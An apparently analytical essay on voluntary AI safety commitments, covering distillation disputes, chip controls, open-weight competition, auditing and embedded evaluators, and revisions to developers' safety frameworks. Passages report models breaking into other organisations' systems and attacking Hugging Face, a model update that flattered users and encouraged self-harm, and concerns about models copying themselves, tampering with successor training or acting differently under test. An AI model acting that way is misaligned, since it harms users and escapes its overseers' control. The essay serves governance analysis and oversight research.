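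The exclusion probably won't persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to publish their best models, because they would be giving away their main source of income to avoid a month's delay. It matters more to a company like Meta, which could either publish its models or keep them closed. It changes little directly for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to submit models to the National Security Agency under any rules, but their competitors may now wait longer before each release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser to the Biden White House, told Axios that the framework could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

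Testing an open model can be useful even though users can strip out its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. Testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, as DeepSeek's new policy requires its own staff to do. This is a better answer to the common objection that such testing is pointless than MacCarthy's reply that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models. That reply is true, but it understates how much harder it is to get around safeguards on a closed model.

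### How distillation defeats exclusion

The incumbents would like to withhold their models' abilities from competitors that don't share their costs. Distillation makes this difficult for any company that sells access to its models. A distiller sends the stronger model many prompts, saves the answers, and uses each prompt and its answer as an example to train a weaker model. Training adjusts the weaker model's weights so that it becomes more likely to give similar answers. The distiller doesn't need the stronger model's weights.

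Developers can train a model on another model's grades and reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade work against a marking scheme, which produces scores that a model can be trained to raise. It also alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A weaker model can learn more from these steps than from the answer alone.

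Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. Since September 2025 it has also refused to serve companies anywhere whose majority owners are in China or other restricted regions, according to Senate testimony by its head of national security, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). Distillers get around the ban through resellers that run large networks of false accounts and replace each account that Anthropic closes. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of ordinary customers.

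| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic made the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 |

The Alibaba figure comes from a letter to the Senate described in Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The exchanges took place over about six weeks through almost 25,000 accounts, or roughly 26 a day per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a single account might not look suspicious. Anthropic says it finds distillers by looking for coordinated accounts that send thousands of variations on the same request.

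Anthropic attributed the February campaigns to particular laboratories using IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. The account data reportedly led to named researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. Outsiders can't check most of this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much a model improved. DeepSeek allegedly accounted for under 1 per cent of the February exchanges, so it would be unfair to treat all four companies as equally dependent on Claude.

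When Anthropic released a new model during the alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This suggests that some followers depend on what the leaders release, at least for programming and similar skills.

Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters, but China's Ministry of Commerce responded to a similar American accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. The ministry rejects the claim that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Anthropic agrees that the method is common, since laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.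 Critics of the American companies note that these companies defend their own collection of other people's data as fair use (Fortune, 2026).

### What the incumbents have done about it

Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum have joined it in condemning the practice. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which distillers used most often. It is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training data without making them worse for customers.

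They have also asked for government help. On 23 April the White House's science office published a memo calling for companies and officials to share more information about distillation. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai criticised the memo as part of a new round of technology controls. Export law doesn't yet cover distillation. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, says in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The proposed Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to some use of American technology through cloud services, but it was still in committee in June. A separate bill against distillation had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously.

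Even a complete success would do little to strengthen voluntary safety rules, because it would protect every closed American developer, including any without a safety framework. It would weaken outsiders' models and so reduce the business that members lose to them, but it would not reward anyone for joining.

### Chips as a controlled input

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Few companies can manufacture these chips, so they are easier to withhold than a model's answers. Developers need the chips to train models, serve customers and even distil on a large scale.

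China is well behind in chips. In December 2025 Chhabra, citing testimony by Commerce Department officials, said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that American companies probably made about a hundred times as many. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge".

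These figures overstate what the controls achieve, because Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Anthropic itself lists several ways they get access to them. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. DeepSeek reportedly trained its latest model on banned chips. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their models in data centres in South-East Asia, which is lawful because the controls cover chip sales but not remote use.

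The controls have also had less effect on models than on chips, since the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind American ones. Anthropic thinks closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months. This is a forecast by a company that would benefit from those measures, and nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. Some people expect the controls to push China into building a better chip industry. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on one before 2022 and still struggles to make the most advanced parts.

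A longer lead would still help the incumbents' safety rules by keeping their precautions useful for longer. Anthropic also argues that close competition makes companies rush their tests and makes governments reluctant to regulate.

US export controls on chips don't encourage Chinese developers to be careful. DeepSeek would get no more chips by adopting a release policy than by ignoring safety altogether. Offering chips in return for independent testing would reward good conduct, but it would also help a rival that American officials want to slow down, so they are unlikely to make the offer.

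### Competing with a free model

Customers who insist on safety can reward a developer directly, as Ford rewarded suppliers that met the environmental standard. This reward is weaker when the alternatives are good and cheap. A closed rival has to charge enough to recover the cost of training its model. But when a developer publishes its model's weights, any cloud company can offer the model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of running it.

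Suppose a bank values a member's model at 100, including 15 for the developer's safety assurances. It values an open-weight model at 70 and would spend 20 to run it, leaving a net gain of 50. The bank will therefore pay the member up to 50, which is 100 minus the gain from the open-weight model. If serving the bank costs the member 30, the member can make a profit of 20. Without the assurances, the bank would pay only 35 and the profit would be 5, so the assurances are worth 15 to the member.

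Now a better open-weight model comes out, which the bank values at 85. The bank's net gain from using the free model rises to 65, so it will pay the member at most 35, which leaves the member a profit of 5. Without the assurances, the bank would pay only 20, which is less than the member's cost of serving it, and the member would lose the sale. The assurances are therefore now worth 5 to the member, although the bank values them as much as before. If the bank valued the open model at 90, the assurances would be worth nothing to the member.

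| Bank's value for the open model | Member's profit with assurances | Member's profit without them | Reward for the assurances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| 85 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but the effect would apply to any premium customers pay, whether for testing, privacy or the developer's reputation. Customers who test an open model themselves also need less assurance from a developer. The effect is weakest where a buyer will not consider the free model at all. A government agency with a rule against Chinese software is one example, and a company that needs the best model may be another.

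The evidence on how many Western businesses have switched is poor. MacCarthy writes that American start-ups and larger companies widely use Chinese open models. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov in June that large companies, especially American ones, don't yet trust them. Anthropic says businesses have adopted Chinese open-weight models less widely than closed frontier models. None of the three gives a number of companies or a share of spending.

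They could all be right, because a start-up may try a Chinese model on a small product long before a bank approves one. Airbnb's customer service agent shows that at least one large American company has gone further. Download counts are large but are weak evidence of business use. GLM-5.3's early downloads could have come from companies, students or automated systems anywhere, and one download can serve thousands of customers or none. Rolfes's remark also predates Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which narrowed the gap in quality. For now, large customers probably still pay the incumbents a premium because they trust them, but the incumbents can't count on keeping that premium if open models keep improving.

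### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

American officials have considered several ways to keep Chinese models away from those customers. According to Axios, in 2025 the administration discussed an order that would let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered restrictions based on supply chain security, as well as adding Chinese developers to its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Two other agencies discussed an official warning against using the models, and by November 2026 officials were considering the disclosure rule described earlier.

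Opponents say a ban would not work. MacCarthy quotes the technology writer Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, because published weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run models on a large cloud service, and American law can reach both. A ban would push a dangerous model into the same parts of the internet as stolen credit cards. Some criminals would still find it there, but ordinary businesses would not look.

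Peng's objection is strong if a ban is meant to stop terrorists or foreign hackers, but much weaker if it is meant to protect the incumbents' income, because law-abiding companies are the ones that pay for AI. A ban could therefore be quite effective as a commercial barrier while doing little about misuse, which was Amodei's objection to one. Start-ups that depend on cheap models would pay more, and the American companies that gained customers would not have to do anything for safety in return.

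MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class, but would require all models, open or closed and from any country, to pass a safety review before entering the American market. Hosting or selling a model that failed would be illegal. Of the measures under discussion, this comes closest to a club benefit, because Moonshot or DeepSeek could earn it by testing their models and lose it by refusing. MacCarthy adds that the requirement would give the United States more to offer China in talks on AI safety, and that exempting open models would give up this leverage without getting anything in return.

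The plan would need an act of Congress, since the June order rules out compulsory licensing under the present scheme. It would also need published standards, because foreign developers can't meet classified ones. It would work only while developers considered American customers worth the trouble of a review. A Chinese company that earned most of its money at home could publish its weights without applying, and people outside the United States could still download them.

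## Whether anyone can check that the rules are kept

Customers and governments can reward careful developers only if they can tell which ones are careful. Members of a voluntary programme need the same information about one another because, as Ostrom found, cheating tends to spread when nobody checks for it. How much anyone can check depends on which part of a developer's work they want to see and whether the developer publishes its weights.

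### Four things to check

A company's published safety framework is the easiest part to check, because anyone can read it, score it, and notice when a promise is missing from a later version. But reading the framework doesn't show whether the company follows it.

Outsiders can also test a finished model to measure what it can do and how easily its safeguards fail. It is much harder for them to see what happens inside the company, including whether staff ran the tests they promised, what managers did about a worrying result, who can copy the weights, and how the company uses models it hasn't released. Checking how people use a model after release is a separate task, because a model that passed every test may still help someone commit a crime.

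| What to check | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Anyone can read it | Anyone can read it |
| Finished model | Outsiders test it through the developer's service, or with special permission | Anyone can download it, test it and retrain it |
| Conduct inside the company | Only people the developer admits can see it | Only people the developer admits can see it |
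| Use after release | The developer can see requests and close accounts | A cloud company can watch its own customers, but nobody can watch every copy |

Open weights make a finished model easier to check, because the developer can't change the model halfway through a test or close the tester's account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders can do this even if the developer has joined no programme and would prefer them not to. American and British government testers don't need permission from Moonshot or Z.ai to examine weights those companies have published, but they need OpenAI's cooperation to examine a model it keeps private.

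It is also nearly impossible to check how people use a model once its weights are open. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not monitor or withdraw those copies.

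Some misuse of open models is visible because people share what they make. Thousands of open-weight text models have been retrained to remove their safeguards, and modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. But download counts don't show how people use their copies, and people planning serious harm are unlikely to publish what they make. Researchers are working on ways to trace a modified model or its output back to the original, but Casper and colleagues still list this among the field's unsolved problems.

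A voluntary programme that includes open-weight developers can at least partly check a rule about testing before publication by repeating the tests on the published weights, but it can't check a rule about what users do with the weights afterwards. Closed developers could comply with a rule about use and prove it to an auditor from their own records, which outsiders can't see unless the company shares them.

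### Scores on the 2023 commitments

The most thorough check of public evidence is a peer-reviewed study that Wang and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. They scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House on the eight commitments, which cover testing, sharing information, guarding model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-made content, public reporting, research on harm to society, and using AI for public benefit.

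The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, the three indicators for the promise to guard model weights were whether the company has cybersecurity practices for the weights, has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and limits access to the people who need it. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

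| Companies | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 53.3 |
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0 |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6 |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3 |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4 |
| Ten other companies | 40.7 |

OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80. The best results were for labelling AI-made audio and images, where 14 companies got full marks. Several of them got those marks only because they don't make models that produce audio or images, which inflated their averages.

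Companies scored worst on guarding model weights, where eleven got zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9 per cent in one place, which is impossible if eleven scored zero and none got full marks, as it reports.) Eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of danger the commitments named.

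Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher than later ones because the commitments fitted what the first companies were already doing. If so, the gap may not show that newcomers take a programme less seriously. A late start doesn't explain much of the gap either, since the first two groups signed two months apart and both had over 15 months before the scoring.

The scores match Forum membership more closely than the date of signing. Inflection, which signed in July 2023 but never joined the Forum, scored 36.7 per cent, below the average for the September group. Companies also received credit for sharing information about risks if they belonged to the Forum, although that indicator was worth only a thirtieth of the total.

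Many of the later signatories, including Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, were not new frontier developers. Wang and colleagues complain that some promises made little sense for companies that largely don't develop their own models. The sample did not include xAI, Mistral or any Chinese company, so it is weak evidence of how a new frontier developer would behave after signing.

### What public evidence cannot show

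A score of zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public proof. The company may have kept the promise without saying so. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company has good reason not to describe exactly how it guards its weights.

A point is also weaker evidence than it appears, because Wang and colleagues relied on documents the companies chose to publish and left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This was fair to the companies, since each could improve its score by disclosing more, but a company that described its tests in detail and then ignored the results could still do well. OpenAI had the highest score for 2024. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its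 models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The report doesn't contradict the score, which covers an earlier period, but reading published documents would not have uncovered such conduct.

Vague promises also let companies decide for themselves that they have complied. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information on risks, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems.

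Even honest and complete documents might not show that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies publish what their models can do, but they would surely do that anyway to sell the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did for each promise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that already lists the company's promises alongside its actions, though they don't vouch for the page's accuracy. Such reports would save researchers a long search, but somebody would still have to check them.

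### The White House accord

The next commitments went further towards outside checking. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta.

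The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensures that they don't break into systems "in unintended ways".
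2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets no deadline for a company to appoint its auditor and no penalty for never appointing one.

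The outside auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which gave no one the job of checking whether companies kept them. Much of the rest of the accord is not new. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices, and that controls like those in the first layer had failed to keep OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face. The accord also came together quickly. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before.

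Under the accord, the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. Early Responsible Care had a similar fault, since its codes specified which procedures chemical companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut.

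The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and nothing in the four layers obliges the company to publish them. This matters because the accord has no formal penalty. Suppose that a company would gain *g* by quietly breaking a rule, that an auditor has a chance *q* of noticing, and that exposure would cost the company *L*. Self-interest will keep it honest only if

*qL* > *g*.

If *g* is 10 and the auditor would notice a violation half the time, *L* has to be more than 20. An auditor raises *q*, but *L* depends on who finds out about the violation. Customers, recruits and regulators can't react to a report that only directors have read. The nuclear industry also kept its inspection reports from the public, but it showed every chief executive how the other companies' plants had performed.

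Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, didn't sign the accord, and neither did Mistral, DeepSeek or any other developer from outside the United States. The accord can't make the signatories' strongest foreign rivals easier to check, although some of them have made separate arrangements, such as DeepSeek's rules for testing its models. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on. Basu reports that Amodei also called it a start, while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

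### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has let outsiders see more than the accord requires. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so checking the final version could not have prevented the attack. A model the company already uses for its own work might also run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training.

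Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that the risk depends on the company as well as the model. Someone has to find out whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it uses the model, and what staff do when they see something alarming. Tests of the finished model are also harder to trust because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

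In September Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face incident. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the six-person team company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with Hugging Face and others.

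When METR reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026, it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of its questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. But a reviewer who relies on answers can miss problems it didn't think to ask about, which someone working inside the company with access to internal tools could find.

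Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic says that some safety information would help attackers and that some, such as how much computing power it uses, is commercially sensitive. Both are fair reasons for a redaction, but commercial sensitivity could apply to a lot of information. In its earlier review, METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence that readers couldn't see, and doing the same would help here.

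Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and rule out anyone who holds shares in the company they assess. But few organisations can do this work, and even those without shares are under pressure to keep the goodwill of the companies they assess. Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily and could presumably end it, so METR may find it awkward to publish a damning report on a company it hopes to keep studying. Six people also can't look at everything in a company that has recruited thousands. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

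OpenAI has partly followed Anthropic's lead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that the agreements were voluntary, but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI called them a first phase and presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning the September pledge. Mowshowitz worries that the company is retreating from that pledge to the weaker commitment in the accord.

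Google, Meta and xAI promised an outside auditor or evaluator when they signed the accord, but it doesn't require them to give that person an employee's access. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an independent test, but the test examined a finished model and so revealed little about conduct inside the company. Embedded evaluation would be no harder for an open-weight developer than for a closed one, because staff, training and internal tests are equally hidden in both. Developers might find it harder to accept a foreign team, such as one from San Francisco at a Chinese company or one from Beijing at an American company.

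Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that access also achieves little if evaluators lack resources or the company ignores them. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, that evaluators try to confirm or refute them, and that the results be public. A company might claim, for example, that its monitoring covers every internal use of a new model. An evaluator with the right access could find out whether this was true, and readers could understand the result without learning the company's secrets. Testing such claims would be more demanding than testing whether controls work as intended. The paper's argument about final tests holds even though Apollo Research does this work itself and will gain business if the practice spreads.

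### A verifier that companies don't control

Developers that compete closely can't easily inspect one another, because each would have to show its rivals how it trains its models, and competition law might restrict some of what they could discuss. An independent verifier could see several companies' secrets and tell each company only whether the others had kept the rules. In *שיתוף פעולה היסטורי*, a September article for the Israeli technology site People and Computers, Fialkov (פיאלקוב, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were discussing common safety standards and an independent oversight body.

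Independent checks matter most when a company wants to cheat. *Beyond Training* compares twenty ways of overseeing AI models in use, such as checking customers' identities, filtering answers and reporting test results. Fifteen of them use technology that at least one large provider already operates. The study then considers how each would fare against dishonest developers, operators (whoever runs the model and provides it to users, whether the developer or another company), users and people who retrain a model. It considers each of these groups at three levels of skill and resources.

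Most of the methods assume an honest operator. Of the 60 ratings of how well they work against a dishonest one, only 11 are "adequate", and nine of those are for the least capable operators. The ratings are mainly one author's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the twenty methods were for use, agreed exactly on five, and rated the other two slightly lower.

Companies now report their own test results, for example, and an outsider has no way of knowing whether anyone altered them. *Beyond Training* lists what a capable cheat could do: skip the test, test a different model from the one it sells, interfere with the reporting, publish only the good results, or lie about which model is running. An auditor the company chose might miss all of these if the company also chose what the auditor saw.

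One technical remedy is attestation. A protected part of the server's processor records which software and weights the server has loaded, then signs the record with a key that the operator can't easily forge. An outsider could use this record to confirm that customers are getting the same model that the evaluators tested. The four large providers in the study don't yet offer attestation for their hosted models. Even if they did, evaluators would still have to work out whether the model was safe.

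Martin and Kelly (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that frontier development can be limited in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. They are probably right about companies that let auditors in, but this leaves open whether a company has to let them in and whether it can dismiss an auditor it dislikes. Amodei wants legislation to require both audits and embedded evaluators, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect every rival to adopt them voluntarily.

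### Who would remain out of reach

Even a well-funded independent verifier could not check a developer it didn't know about. A company or government that trained a model in secret would publish no policy, release no model and admit no evaluators. In *Beyond Training*, 45 of the 60 ratings against a dishonest developer are "not applicable", because methods that oversee a model in use can't detect what happened during its training. The study leaves that problem to controls on chips and on who can modify weights.

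A government that runs a model on its own servers is almost as hard to check. None of the twenty methods is adequate against it, and only three offer partial protection. Most of them depend on a commercial provider that keeps records and can refuse service, and a state with its own data centres doesn't need one. This limits what any voluntary programme could promise about military use of AI, whichever country's companies joined.

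People who run downloaded weights pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone with a powerful enough computer sends no requests to a provider, so a verifier has nothing to inspect. If they rent a server instead, the cloud company may know who they are and can close their account. Its filters are separate from the model, so they may still work after the user has retrained the model to stop refusing. Many businesses will rent servers to run open models because it is convenient, but a criminal who expects the cloud company to be watching can buy the hardware.

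The best time to check an open-weight model is therefore before publication, when one identifiable company has the only copy. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing such models in stages, so the developer can watch how people use a hosted version and change its plans if something unexpected happens. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 allowed a short period for this. A voluntary programme could ask for a longer delay and for an outside evaluator to see the records, but the developer would have to agree before it knew what the evaluator would find.

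## What the leading developers have done under competition

An auditor can discover whether a developer kept its rules, but a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can drop it from the next version instead of breaking it. Pessimists expect voluntary rules to weaken gradually in this way, so the relevant evidence is first in successive versions of the safety frameworks, and then in what the companies did when caution put them at a disadvantage.

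### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy, sorts the most dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. The first version, from 2023, made no allowance for what competitors did, but the second, from April 2025, does. OpenAI wrote in its summary that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

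Before using the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support this. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Critics also objected that the update had made testing for disinformation voluntary.

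Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London research organisation, examined the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. Their paper, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), found that at least six measured risk partly against rivals' models. OpenAI was not the first developer to do this, and the other two main incumbents had also moved toward it.

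| Developer | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: may loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments | October 2024: may lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: no such clause | February 2025: following its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. September 2025: may lower security for a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security |
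| OpenAI | 2023: no such clause | April 2025: may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind dropped the broad sentence from February but still warned that its security measures would be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. In April 2026 the company raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, suggests that the company still links the full benefit of these measures to adoption by the rest of the industry.

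The argument for such clauses is that a refusal may protect nobody if a careless rival's model already gives the same help. OpenAI used this marginal-risk reasoning for gpt-oss. The Frontier Model Forum adds that risk standards fixed at one time "could handicap development" if other developers take fewer precautions.

### When copying a careless rival adds risk

To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Both are hard to establish from outside. In May 2025 Anthropic was not sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, so it applied the stricter protections as a precaution. It would know less about a competitor's model, and the competitor may keep some of its safeguards secret.

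Even if a developer judges its rival correctly, relaxing a safeguard can add to the harm, because some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without a particular safeguard gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in 100,000. A small rival with a million users would harm ten people. If a leader with 500 million users then removed the same safeguard, it would harm another 5,000. The rival's earlier release is therefore no excuse for this kind of harm.

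The excuse is stronger for deliberate misuse, though Williams and colleagues find gaps there too. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may not know that an obscure model would help, or may find it hard to run. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either is alone. For loss of control, a second unsafe model adds to the danger. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does is just under 2 per cent.

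OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival is weak when the rival releases open weights. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a closed developer could be more protective with almost any filter. The main constraint on OpenAI would then be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

Williams and colleagues describe no case in which a developer had used one of these clauses. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, so its use of the clause should be visible. Without a documented case, the clauses are evidence that the companies prepared to relax their rules under competition, but not that they did so.

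### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier promise. It had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the measures weren't ready.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. For example, strong protection against states stealing model weights used to be one of the company's own future requirements and is now a recommendation. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's thresholds.

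Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. The company still promises to maintain its filters, access controls and security against chemical and biological misuse. It added a public list of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It also added a Risk Report, published every three to six months, that covers its models' overall danger and its reasons for going ahead. The reports include models it uses only internally if they are significantly riskier than its public ones.

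In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

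Another reason was that Anthropic had hoped evidence of danger would lead governments to act, but Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The last reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the highest security standard "currently not possible".

Company representatives emphasized rivals more when they spoke to journalists. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quoted a company statement that mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

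Yet Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it had required the company to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, describes a scenario in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue and set the pace. "Although this situation has not yet arisen," Anthropic thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to accept much of it. The old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if rivals lacked them, so the pause was never unconditional, and they had doubted that the company would actually pause. They also report an argument that the old rules gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, if admitting it meant a ruinous delay. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is harsher and reads the new version as "basically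 giving up on hard commitments".

Both judgements seem fair. A promise that a company would not keep is worth little, but people outside the company had relied on it. A Risk Report that admits to a serious danger will also alarm governments less than a halt would. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will retreat from their promises too, without publishing such reports.

### How new entrants affect the new policy

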